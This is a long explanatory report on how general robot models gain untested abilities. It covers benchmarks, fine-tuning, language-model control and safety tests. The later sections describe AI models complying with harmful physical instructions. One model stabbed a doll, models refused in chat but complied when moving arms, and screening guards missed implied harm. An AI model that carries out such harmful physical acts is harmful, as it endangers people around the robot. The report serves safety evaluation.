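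π0's success rate averaged 17.5 per cent but varied widely between tasks. It succeeded 85.3 per cent of the time on a task with a fridge and never on one with an umbrella. It averaged about 12 per cent on the ten least familiar tasks, but most of that came from one task with a USB stick, on which it succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. A maker who saw only the overall average might conclude that its robot could do nothing new, when it could do two new tasks quite reliably.

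AGNOSTOS is limited as evidence about current robots because it tests only models from 2025 or earlier and controls only the final stage of their training. The large data set first used to train a model such as π0 may have included tasks similar to those in the benchmark.

### The effect of varied data and human video

π0.7's success with new tasks seems to come from the variety of its training data more than from the amount. Ai and colleagues tested this by training two further versions of the model. They removed the 20 per cent of the robot data with the most varied tasks from one version, and a random 20 per cent from the other. Both versions therefore had the same amount of data. On short new tasks, the version without the varied data did much worse than the one with the random cut. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms: more data makes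 each skill more reliable, but variety determines whether a new task is within reach at all.

Makers collect varied data because they want robots that cope with real homes, but the same data also lets the robots do more things that nobody planned, which complicates safety. A maker could limit this by training on fewer kinds of task, but the model would lose much of what makes a general model worth buying.

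Videos of people are a cheap source of varied training data, and models get better at using them as they are trained on more robot data. For Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), researchers treated the human hand as another robot body and recorded its position in space in place of motor commands. They fine-tuned π0.5 on a mixture of these videos and related robot recordings, then tested it on four situations that appeared only in the videos.

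In one of the four situations, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, while the videos showed a person sorting eggs into different cartons by colour. The robot then had to do the same. Across all four, adding the videos roughly doubled performance.

The videos helped much less when the model had learned from little or no varied robot data beforehand. In the egg task, a model trained without the videos stopped improving after about 60 per cent of the robot data, while a model trained with them kept improving. The internal number patterns that the network produced for images of human hands and of robot arms were quite separate in models with little robot training and overlapped in models with a lot.

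A later model may therefore learn a new task from a video that was of little use to an earlier one. If the finding holds for other companies' models, a maker would need to test again after every major retraining, even if it had added no recordings of new tasks. So far the evidence covers four situations and comes from one company.

### Independent tests in late 2026

Physical Intelligence chose the tasks and ran all of the π0.7 tests described above. The largest outside test gives a much less favourable picture of general robot models. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,699 comparisons on real robots between 17 September and 28 October 2026, at 124 sites including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task using the objects at hand, and two models attempted it in turn on the same robot. The evaluator did not know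 which models they were.

The test covered five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models. No system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any category of task (picking and placing, opening and closing, handling cloth or using tools). Together, the systems succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time on tasks that evaluators had rated easy and 0.4 per cent of the time on the hardest. MolmoAct2 performed best of the five VLAs. Some members of the RoboColosseum team had helped to build it, but the blind procedure makes favouritism unlikely.

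π0.7 was not one of the eight systems, so these results do not contradict its builders' figures. The tasks also need not have been new to the models. What the test measured was how a model performs when nobody has prepared it for the particular job, which is close to what a customer would experience.

Its predecessor π0.5 did take part and has appeared in several other recent tests. *MESA* (2026) used a simulator built to test new combinations of skills to evaluate versions of π0.5 trained on real robots. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports its score on 120 simulated tasks, and *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports its score on ten. Together, these results show how much a model's apparent ability depends on the test.

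| Test of π0.5 | Setting | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MESA, no extra training | Simulation | 1.77% of subtasks | *MESA* |
| RoboColosseum, no extra training | Real robots | At most 13% in any category | Nguyen and colleagues |
| RoboLab, 120 tasks, no extra training | Simulation | 28.0% | *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* |
| RoboLab, ten tasks, no extra training | Simulation | 36% | *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* |
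| RoboColosseum, after 100 demonstrations per task | Real Franka arm | 84.0% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| RoboColosseum, after 100 demonstrations per task | Real two-armed robot | 93.6% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| RoboColosseum, after 100 demonstrations per task | Real G1 humanoid | 0% | Nguyen and colleagues |

The MESA figure probably reflects the simulator more than the model, because a policy trained on real camera images may fail in simulation, where everything looks and moves slightly differently. *MESA* warns against drawing conclusions about real-world performance from it. The RoboColosseum results are harder to dismiss. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs without preparation and first after 100 demonstrations per task. A model's poor result without preparation is therefore a bad guide to how well it could work for a customer after modest training.

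Some of the failures were hazardous. In the part of the test that allowed extra training, evaluators stopped one model after a single attempt at opening a drawer, and another after nine attempts with a microwave, because continuing seemed unsafe. No model completed any of the five tasks on the humanoid, but the models met between 13 and 23 per cent of the intermediate goals on average.

Papers on other models from the second half of 2026 report similar results to π0.7's, in less detail. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that LingBot-VA 2.0 learns a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations and can do some new tasks with none. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports strong results in ten categories of task without task-specific training, on a type of robot the model had already trained with. Most such claims are based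 on few attempts. According to *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models*, many studies with real robots run only 10 to 20 attempts per task, and only 16.7 per cent of the papers it surveyed give any measure of statistical uncertainty. If a robot succeeds in eight attempts out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be from 49 to 94 per cent.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

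Success on short new tasks does not carry over directly to long ones. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any failure ruins the job, then the whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | Five steps | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a robot performed five new tasks in a row, each with π0.7's reported success rate of 60 to 80 per cent, it would complete all five between 8 and 33 per cent of the time. To complete all five nine times out of ten, it would need to succeed at each task about 98 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent per task, a job made up of 100 tasks would succeed only 37 per cent of the time.

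For now, the way failures compound across the steps of a long task limits what robots can do unasked or untaught, but training can quickly reduce this limit. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, the base model succeeded in 0.4 per cent of attempts at LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated tasks with several stages. After trial-and-feedback training on other, mostly shorter tasks, it succeeded in 39.0 per cent. If each long task had five equally difficult steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 33 to 83 per cent. Once the model sometimes succeeded, it could learn from its successes, and adding the long tasks to its training raised the overall rate to 53.2 per cent.

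The formula can also be too pessimistic. A robot might handle every step perfectly in seven kitchens out of ten and fail every step in the other three, perhaps because of the lighting. Its average success rate per step would be 70 per cent, so the formula would give it a 17 per cent chance of completing a five-step job, when it would actually complete the job 70 per cent of the time. The only reliable check is to run the whole task, because a maker who tests steps separately and multiplies the results could badly underestimate how often a robot will complete a long task that nobody intended.

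### Does it matter whether an ability is new or recombined?

π0.7 may have done nothing more than rearrange movements it already knew. Ai and colleagues accept this possibility and reply that such "remixing" is the essence of compositional generalisation. In practice, they argue, the user gets the same benefit either way, because the robot does the job without anyone having to collect data for it.

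The distinction is equally unimportant to someone standing next to the robot, but it matters more to a maker trying to predict what the robot can do. If robots can only recombine basic skills, a list of those skills limits what they can do, and a robot that has never practised anything like cutting should not be able to carve a chicken. AGNOSTOS offers some support for this, since π0 did better on tasks that shared an object or movement with its training (21.7 per cent on average) than on tasks that shared neither (about 12 per cent). The USB task is a reason not to rely too heavily on such a list.

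Even if the limit exists, it would be hard to use. A maker that cannot say which tasks were in its model's training data cannot write a complete list of the model's skills. There are also too many combinations to test. With 50 basic skills, there are more than 312 million possible sequences of five. Most would be pointless, but testing them all at one a minute would take almost 600 years.

Testing skills one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. When π0.7 put dishes in the rubbish, it picked things up and let them go just as it does when clearing a table properly, so a test of its grip, speed or force would have found nothing wrong.

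New movements can make a risk assessment inaccurate. When π0.7 gripped cloth from straight above on the UR5e arms, it used a technique its human teachers had not used for folding on the smaller robot. An assessment that assumed the original technique might have the wrong figures for where the arm goes and how hard it presses. Force and speed limits can contain much of that risk because they apply whatever the robot is trying to do. They protect much less against familiar movements in a harmful order, which on present evidence is the more likely way for a robot to do something its maker never tested.

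## Abilities added after a robot is sold

A robot can stay in use for years with the same motors and joints while its software, tools and outside connections change. Each change can let it do tasks it could not do when it was sold. The maker controls some of these changes and may never hear about others.

| Change | Who controls it | Would the maker know? |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | The maker or its model supplier | It would know about the update, but perhaps not about every new ability |
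| Learning pooled across a fleet | Whoever trains the shared model | Only if it does the training or the supplier reports the changes |
| Fine-tuning | The owner, or someone the owner hires | Usually not |
| New gripper or hand | The owner or an installer | Only if it sold the part or somebody asks it for help |
| General language model as planner | The owner and the AI company | Usually not, and the AI company may not know that its model is moving a robot |

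### Updates and pooled learning

A maker that releases an update knows which robots received it but may not know everything the update added. A retrained model can learn skills from data that was of little use to its predecessor, as Physical Intelligence found with human video.

A new model can also enlarge the space in which a robot acts. According to Parada, once Gemini Robotics 2 could control a humanoid's legs, the robot could walk, crouch and stretch to clean up a cluttered room. The demonstrations used a newer body, Apollo 2, so the model was not the only thing that changed. But a new model could bring the same change to a robot that already had working legs, and a risk assessment written for a robot at a table would not cover it.

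In fleet learning, a company trains a shared model on recordings of many robots' work, then sends the result to every robot. A skill that one customer's robot practised can therefore appear on another customer's robot. The fleet may include robots from several makers. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) describes Physical Intelligence's plan to supply one model to any developer, much as programmers now build on online services. A robot maker that buys such a model depends on the supplier to say what has changed. There is little public evidence of customers' robots gaining new tasks this way, so for now it is mostly a prediction based on how the models learn.

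### Fine-tuning by the owner

An owner who wants a robot to do something new can record demonstrations and fine-tune a model on them. This now takes little data. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a VLA small enough to run on the robot's own computer. Parada reports that it adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. Recording 200 examples at two minutes each would take less than seven hours.

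Google DeepMind demonstrated the method on three makes of robot (Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen) but published no success rates for them in the announcement, so the demonstration is better evidence of speed than of reliability. Google DeepMind (2025) trained the first version of the model only for ALOHA robots, then adapted it to a pair of Franka arms, which folded a dress and assembled an industrial belt, and to the Apollo humanoid. When the team taught this version tasks with fewer than 100 examples, it succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent for the best earlier model of its kind.

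Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists the model as available only to trusted testers. But once a tester has it, the robot can work without an internet connection, so Google and the robot's maker may receive no record of what people ask the robot to do.

The two companies may also have declared different purposes for their products. Google's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, written for the first version, describes the model as a general base for a variety of tasks on two-armed robots. The manual for a robot that runs the model might mention only packing boxes. A customer who taught that robot to fold clothes would be going beyond the robot's declared purpose but not the model's.

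Anyone can download the parameters of a model with open weights, such as NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, and nobody has to approve its users. *GR00T N1.6*, by the robotics club ETHRC, tested two downloadable versions on a simulated robot that had to pick up a drink can. The general version failed all 20 attempts, while the version fine-tuned on recordings from that kind of robot succeeded in all 20. One easy task in simulation proves little about homes or factories, and the club was concerned that the fine-tuned model had learned its training examples too narrowly. But π0.5 showed a similarly large improvement on real robot arms in the RoboColosseum tests, after training on 100 demonstrations per task.

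An owner of that kind of robot would not need to record demonstrations, because the fine-tuned version of GR00T can be downloaded. The supplier of an open model cannot take back downloaded copies, so a robot can keep an ability after everyone who helped create that ability has decided it was a mistake.

### New hands and grippers

A new hand can let a robot do more tasks without new training if the model already supports that hand. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, one set of model parameters controlled both Apollo 2, with two kinds of hand, and a pair of Franka arms with an ordinary gripper.

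Success rates varied. With the five-fingered SharpaWave hand, Apollo 2 screwed in a light bulb 36 per cent of the time and completed a dustpan task 32 per cent of the time. With Inspire hands, it picked objects up from a shelf 76.3 per cent of the time but from the floor only 45.7 per cent. The Franka arms succeeded 89.6 per cent of the time on precise insertion tasks. Because the tasks differed, the figures don't show which hand is best, but they do mean that a maker cannot assume its tests still apply after an owner changes the hand, whether the new one is more or less capable.

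### Language models in control: "Claude plays robotics"

Connecting a general language model is the easiest way to add abilities to a robot that accepts commands from outside software. Hansen and Xu have published the code that lets Gemini Robotics ER 2 direct Boston Dynamics' Spot, and any developer can adapt it.

The most thorough study of what such models can do with a robot is Anthropic's "Claude plays robotics", from July 2026. Berman and colleagues tested twelve general-purpose models from five companies. The simulated bodies included simple devices, such as a pendulum to balance and a set of pinball flippers, as well as a four-legged robot (Unitree's Go2), a humanoid (Unitree's G1) and a Franka arm. The team also ran informal trials with a real Go2.

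The models had up to four ways to control each body. They could set the forces or movements directly at every step, write a program to do so, train a new policy by trial and feedback, or give instructions to a policy that someone else had already trained. Berman and colleagues averaged most of the results into one normalised score across the bodies and tasks, which rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview.

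When the models controlled the arm directly, they succeeded between 0 and 5.5 per cent of the time on 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Newer models got further before failing and were more likely to touch and grasp the right object. Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent when it could move a marker over the camera image and get back a description of what was there and its distance.

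The models had more trouble controlling legged robots. None got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, though several wrote programs that kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. The simulation paused while the models computed, which made balancing easier. A real robot would need about 83 commands a second to stay balanced, and the models produced fewer than one every two seconds.

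With a pretrained walking policy, the model only had to choose a direction and speed, and the results were much better. Mythos Preview scored up to 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks, including mazes and searches for hidden objects. Such walking policies are available for most commercial four-legged robots. However, no model could guide the real Go2 through a full lap of the office corridors, and one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, made it charge at a glass door after mistaking a reflection for the table it was looking for.

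The team also had the language models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct. MolmoAct proposed each arm movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. On the 40 familiar kitchen tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the language models supervising it. Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overruled MolmoAct too often.

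The result changed on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Several models now helped, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the attempts. There were only 36 attempts per model, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but for capability drift it matters more that there is a benefit at all. A maker could test the VLA and find that it always failed these tasks, while an AI company could test its language model on direct control and find that it almost always failed. Neither would discover what the two can do together. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do as part of a robot.

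### Project Fetch

One practical obstacle to adding abilities is getting an unfamiliar robot to accept commands at all. Anthropic studied this in *Project Fetch* (2025). It randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams that each had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team with Claude also nearly drove its robot into the other team's table, after ordering it to move at one metre per second for five seconds with less than five metres of free floor.

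This was a single day's work by two small teams of people who use Claude every day, so the exact speed-up means little. In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, published seven months later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the commands. The model took about nine and a half minutes to do the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Opus 4.1, the model available in 2025, had failed to connect to the robot without human help.

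Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot into position behind the ball but controlled the pushes poorly. The robot's own software controlled its legs throughout, so the experiment did not test low-level control.

Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to make its models better at robotics, and they attribute the gains to more general progress. If that is right, even the company that trains a language model may not expect the robot abilities that come with it.

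### Newer models

GPT-6 Astra is a rough example of how robots can gain abilities after they are sold. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 and promoted it for office work and other computer tasks. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that an OpenAI employee used it the following week to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. OpenAI had promised in *GPT-6 Astra* to give paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers access within days of the launch, so robot owners could soon try it too.

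Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, then gave Astra 2,100 attempts at 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Astra chose where each gripper should go, without help from a robot policy, and conventional software worked out the joint movements. It succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time on average, while the best of the 40 published robot policies on the same benchmark reached 19.3 per cent. The comparison slightly favours Astra, because it received a written description of each task and its scoring that the published policies did not. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had the same description and controls but succeeded only 0.9 per cent of the time.

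Astra was good at working out what a task required but bad at delicate movements, succeeding on 4 per cent of attempts at precision tasks. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on real robots, but stopped after it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment.

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra scored 83.5 per cent on varied versions of 40 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. Three months earlier, the best model in Anthropic's study had scored 5.5 per cent on a similar set. Astra had extra help, including demonstrations and data about the cameras, so the models themselves improved less than these two figures suggest. On a real two-armed robot, Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts without a demonstration and in 20 of 25 after one demonstration of a similar task.

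An owner could add an ability in minutes by showing the model an example, since this requires no training, but the method is unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra an example from a different arrangement of the same task, its success rate fell from 22.9 per cent to 17.9 per cent with images and to 12.9 per cent with text. *VICTR* (2026) also reports that demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5.

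A new ability could also consist of a text file. In a test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each language model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid and then keeps only the notes and code it wrote. If a real robot gained an ability this way, a maker that checked only the version of its neural network would miss it.

The models have kept improving since September. The robotics company XDOF has a test that gives models 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6 per cent and that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 per cent two months later. The newer model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in this test.

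### Can a maker's list go out of date by itself?

If an owner controls a robot arm through an online language model and the AI company replaces that model with a better one, the arm may become able to do new tasks overnight, even though neither its maker nor its owner has changed anything. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Astra is good evidence for this, because the success rate rose about 25-fold while the controls stayed the same.

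The argument applies only to robots that accept commands from outside software. If a maker sells a sealed robot that runs only approved programs, the list will go out of date only when the maker updates those programs or somebody breaks in. Makers often have good commercial reasons to leave the robot open, since customers want to connect it to their own systems. Leaving it open is a choice with foreseeable results, so "without any change by the maker" doesn't mean the maker had no part in the robot's new abilities. Legal duties may also depend on who made the change.

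Sceptics reply that these added abilities are too slow and unreliable to matter, and they have plenty of evidence. Zhou and colleagues measured an average of 7.8 minutes per attempt on the kitchen and tabletop tasks and 28.4 minutes on a harder set, roughly nine to ten times as long as specialised robot models took. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that when Astra directly controlled the legs of a four-legged robot, the run lasted five seconds because the model was too slow. *Robot dogs were supposed to help humans* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Dimensional, a company that makes AI software for robot dogs, advertised for human walkers at $20 an hour, who might have to carry the machines home.

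Slowness seriously limits a robot that has to balance or catch something. It matters much less for an arm bolted to a table, which can wait for the next command, or for a robot whose own walking policy keeps it upright. An owner can also use the language model only as a planner and leave the fast movements to a VLA.

Unreliability is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because robots are quickly becoming more reliable. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five robot benchmarks that the best available system completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, then to 43 per cent in the next three months. Playground still considers most tasks with real robots unsolved.

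An unreliable robot can also be dangerous. A person with a harmful aim can retry after a failure, and the models seldom refuse (Downing, *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, 2026). Failed attempts at harmless tasks can also do damage. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Astra correctly identified its task, which was to swap the fruit and vegetables on a shelf, but knocked the shelf over.

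The sceptics are therefore right that few owners could get dependable paid work from a robot this way today, but that is little reason for a maker to leave the added abilities out of its safety tests. The maker of an open robot would need to repeat those tests when a much better language model appears, and record which model it used. A test with GPT-5.5 in the summer of 2026 would have shown almost no ability to control an arm directly, and that result would have been out of date by September.

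## Harmful tasks built from ordinary skills

A home robot that can put a spoon in a drawer can probably put a knife in a toy box, although its maker may never have tested it with either. The argument that robots acquire harmful abilities along with useful ones has three premises:

1. A manipulation skill, such as grasping, carrying or pouring, works the same way whatever its purpose.
2. Many harmful acts in a home or hospital break down into such skills.
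3. A model will usually try to perform these acts if someone asks it to.

If all three claims are true, a robot's undeclared abilities will come to include harmful tasks as its ordinary skills improve, even if nobody trains it to do harm. The two claims about skills are fairly well supported. The claim about willingness is true of some leading models and some kinds of harm, but whether it holds depends heavily on the software around the model.

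### The same movement for different purposes

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested VLAs on instructions that kept the act, objects and scene the same and changed only the purpose. Some instructions stated a harmful purpose openly and others only implied it. These VLAs could output only movements, so they had no way to refuse. For this reason, the study also tested guards, which are separate programs that screen instructions. The guards mostly caught instructions that stated the harm bluntly. In the worst case, 95 per cent of harmful runs ended with the task done and no warning.

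The researchers also used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to test whether harmful instructions could be distinguished from harmless ones using only the patterns of numbers inside the networks. The probe separated them almost perfectly in the language and vision-language models on which the VLAs were built. After robot training it did much worse, especially when the harm was only implied. Robot training therefore seems to weaken a distinction the network had learned from text. However, the distinction may survive in a form that a simple classifier can't detect, and the finding covers only two model families.

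The result fits how VLAs learn, because a recording of a gripper lifting a cup looks the same whatever the operator wanted the cup for. π0.7 likewise put crockery in the rubbish using only its ordinary grasp.

Purpose can still affect how a robot moves. Breaking a wrist takes more force than supporting an injured one, so a force limit can prevent the first and allow the second. A force limit does not help when the harm comes from what the objects are. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm that follows a collision-free path but lowers an electronic device into water. Avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean is called semantic safety.

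### Harmful acts as combinations of skills

The clearest evidence that harmful and helpful tasks use the same skills comes from a simulated hospital room. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) studies a robot whose language-model planner can use 11 skills, such as going to a named place or picking up an object. Language models wrote 270 harmful instructions for this robot, 30 in each of nine categories, including physical abuse, theft of medical supplies, tampering with medical devices and delaying an emergency response.

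A newer model then rewrote all 270 instructions as harmless ones of similar length and structure, each of which the robot could carry out with one to four uses of the same 11 skills. A maker who had only the list of skills could not tell which of the two sets of instructions the robot was built for.

This result partly reflects the study's design, since Nakao and Takemoto asked only for harms that the robot's skills allowed. The data set leaves out harmful acts that need unusual strength or precision, so it can't be used to estimate what share of all harmful acts a robot could perform. Some of the harms don't require the robot to handle anything. It can delay an emergency response by ignoring an alarm, or obstruct a nurse by standing in the way.

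Other instructions are harmful only because of who gives them. In one example of device tampering, the instruction is to increase the oxygen supply from a life-support machine, which could be right if a doctor had ordered it.

### RoboHarm

The best-known test of whether models will attempt harmful tasks is RoboHarm, which the evaluation company Robocurve published on 18 September 2026. According to the start-up investor Y Combinator, Robocurve also makes Inspect Robots, the open-source software that ran the trials. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the experiment scene by scene.

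Three policies took turns controlling a pair of real robot arms, each with six joints and a simple gripper. Two of the policies, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, sent commands to the arms through software, and the third was the VLA MolmoAct2. The test used five hazardous scenes with one instruction each. Every policy received each instruction 20 times, for 100 trials per policy and 300 in all.

| Type of hazard (20 trials per policy) | Astra completed | Fable completed | Fable refused |
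|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against a human figure (a baby doll) | 17 | 0 | 20 |
| Pressurised container and heat | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| Battery and water | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Household chemicals that react dangerously | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Metal tool and electrical appliance | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| **All scenes** | **60** | **34** | **20** |

Astra refused twice for safety reasons and once for another reason, and attempted the task in the other 97 trials. In the doll scene, Astra made 19 attempts and completed 17, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026). Fable attempted the task in 80 trials. MolmoAct2, which cannot refuse in words, completed 6. The 97 per cent attempt rate is Astra's alone, though Leong (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times*, attributes it to the AI models in general.

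Fable looks considerably safer than Astra in the totals mostly because of the doll scene, which accounts for 17 of Astra's 26-task lead in completed tasks. In the other four scenes, Astra completed 43 of 80 tasks and Fable completed 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fable was more successful than Astra with the pressurised container.

The doll scene was also the only one whose instruction named a violent act. In the chemical scene, for instance, the instruction referred to two containers without saying that their contents were dangerous together. To refuse, a model had to read the labels or recognise the objects, know how they react, and connect that to the movement it was about to make. Fable reliably refused open violence, but these results show no sign that it connected the objects to the danger in the other four scenes.

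RoboHarm also supports the claim that harmful tasks break down into ordinary skills, because its scenes need only grasping, carrying, placing, inserting and pouring. Like useful tasks, the harmful ones were harder when they required precision. Astra was least successful with the metal tool and the appliance, which required it to fit one object into another.

The experiment is small. Repeating one instruction 20 times gives a good estimate of how a model responds to that instruction, but little evidence of how it would respond to different wording. Fable's 80 trials without a refusal, 20 for each of four instructions, are closer to four observations than to 80. According to Popular AI, Robocurve's records also don't fully establish whether each appliance was on or what every container held, so the results are much weaker evidence of how many attempts would injure someone than of what models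 will attempt. A person could do all five tasks by hand, so the experiment also can't show whether a robot gives a wrongdoer any new ability.

A doll can't be hurt, and a model may have inferred this from the scene. That could explain the doll scene but not the others, where the hazard would come from heat, electricity or chemistry and wouldn't depend on a person being the target.

### Failure is not refusal

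A refusal is a model's explicit decision not to carry out an instruction. A robot that reaches for the knife and drops it has failed, which is a different thing, although both outcomes reduce the number of completed tasks. The two are easy to separate with a short formula:

share completed = share attempted × share of attempts that succeed

For Astra this is 0.97 × 0.62 = 0.60, and for Fable it is 0.80 × 0.43 = 0.34. MolmoAct2 can't refuse, so its 0.06 mostly reflects a lack of skill.

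The difference between refusing a harmful task and failing at it matters because robots are becoming more skilful. If all three policies finished 95 per cent of what they attempted and refused as often as they do now, GPT-6.2 Astra would complete about 92 harmful tasks in 100 and Fable 76. MolmoAct2 would complete 95 if it attempted everything. It had the best safety record in September and would then have the worst, even though it refused no less often than before. Such an improvement could come quickly, since Astra doubled its predecessor's score on real robot arms within two months.

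Other studies distinguish failure from refusal in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues' RoboRisk benchmark includes a category of requests that a robot ought to refuse. They count every run in that category without actual or potential harm as a safe success, so a robot that tries and fails harmlessly can get the same mark as one that declines. Nakao and Takemoto avoid this problem by assuming that every skill works and measuring only which actions the planner chooses, so a robot would get no credit for being too clumsy to carry out a harmful plan.

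A low harm rate can also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues tested the Dream API, an online service that supplies a policy for two-armed robots, on 13 tasks adapted from RoboRisk. It did no harm in 39 runs, but it succeeded safely in only 28 per cent of them and did not put down a plate even when the instruction was safe. Much of its safety came from doing very little, but a buyer who saw only the harm rate would think it was the safest system in the study.

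### From text to robot control

Many of the models that comply with a harmful request when controlling a robot will refuse the same request in a chat window. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), a later paper by the RoboHarm team, tested seven leading models on the same tasks and objects, changing only whether the model answered in text or controlled a robot. The team ran the full comparison in simulation, then gave six of the models 864 trials on a real two-armed robot. Two models that had refused 76 and 100 per cent of the requests in text refused none in 201 trials on the real robot.

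Refusal rates in simulation were close to those on the real robot. This is useful for makers because a simulated test is much cheaper and can't hurt anybody.

The team found four kinds of failure in the transcripts of the real trials: uncertainty about what the cameras showed, mistaken perception, faulty reasoning, and misalignment, where the model's behaviour didn't match the values it was supposed to follow. These failures need different remedies, since training a model to refuse more firmly wouldn't help a robot that has mistaken one container for another.

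*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) offers a further explanation. The control software, Inspect Robots, calls the model repeatedly, and each call returns one movement towards the user's goal. No step in this loop checks whether the robot should carry out the instruction at all. In 15 trials across three household tasks with this software, Astra never refused and completed the harm in four. But the loop can't be the whole explanation. Fable refused the doll task in all 20 trials with the same software, so a model can refuse there if it recognises the harm clearly enough.

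Robots can also cause harm by misunderstanding their surroundings, which has little to do with their willingness to cause it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always safe in text, but they often misunderstood the scene when they controlled a simulated robot. Even the smallest-scale failures could be serious. Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the scenarios to expose failures, so these rates don't measure how often such things would happen in a real home.

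The remaining evidence on willingness is mixed, and much of the variation comes from the choice of model and test. The 72 language models that Nakao and Takemoto tested violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles in an average of 54.4 per cent of responses. The median was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for models with open weights. The models refused superficially plausible instructions, such as changing a device or delaying an emergency response, less often than openly destructive ones. Fable's RoboHarm results show the same pattern. Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the responses, and the researchers checked 45 of its judgements by hand. They switched off extended reasoning for nearly all the models, which may have made some look less safe than they are in ordinary use.

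*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2025), an earlier study, concerns abuse by people the victim may know. The team based its harmful tasks on research and FBI reports about technology-based abuse, such as stalking with tracking tags and hidden cameras (Lindahl, 2025). The tasks took place in ordinary settings, such as helping in a kitchen and caring for an older adult, and some requests were explicit while others were implied. Separate experiments tested whether the models would treat people differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability, according to PsyPost's *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior*.

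King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. A model that refused nearly everything would still fail after a single approval, and approving a command is only the first step in carrying it out. The study's main contribution is to cover harms such as helping someone watch or control a member of the household. A robot may do this without touching anything sharp, hot or poisonous, so RoboHarm's scenes would not reveal the problem.

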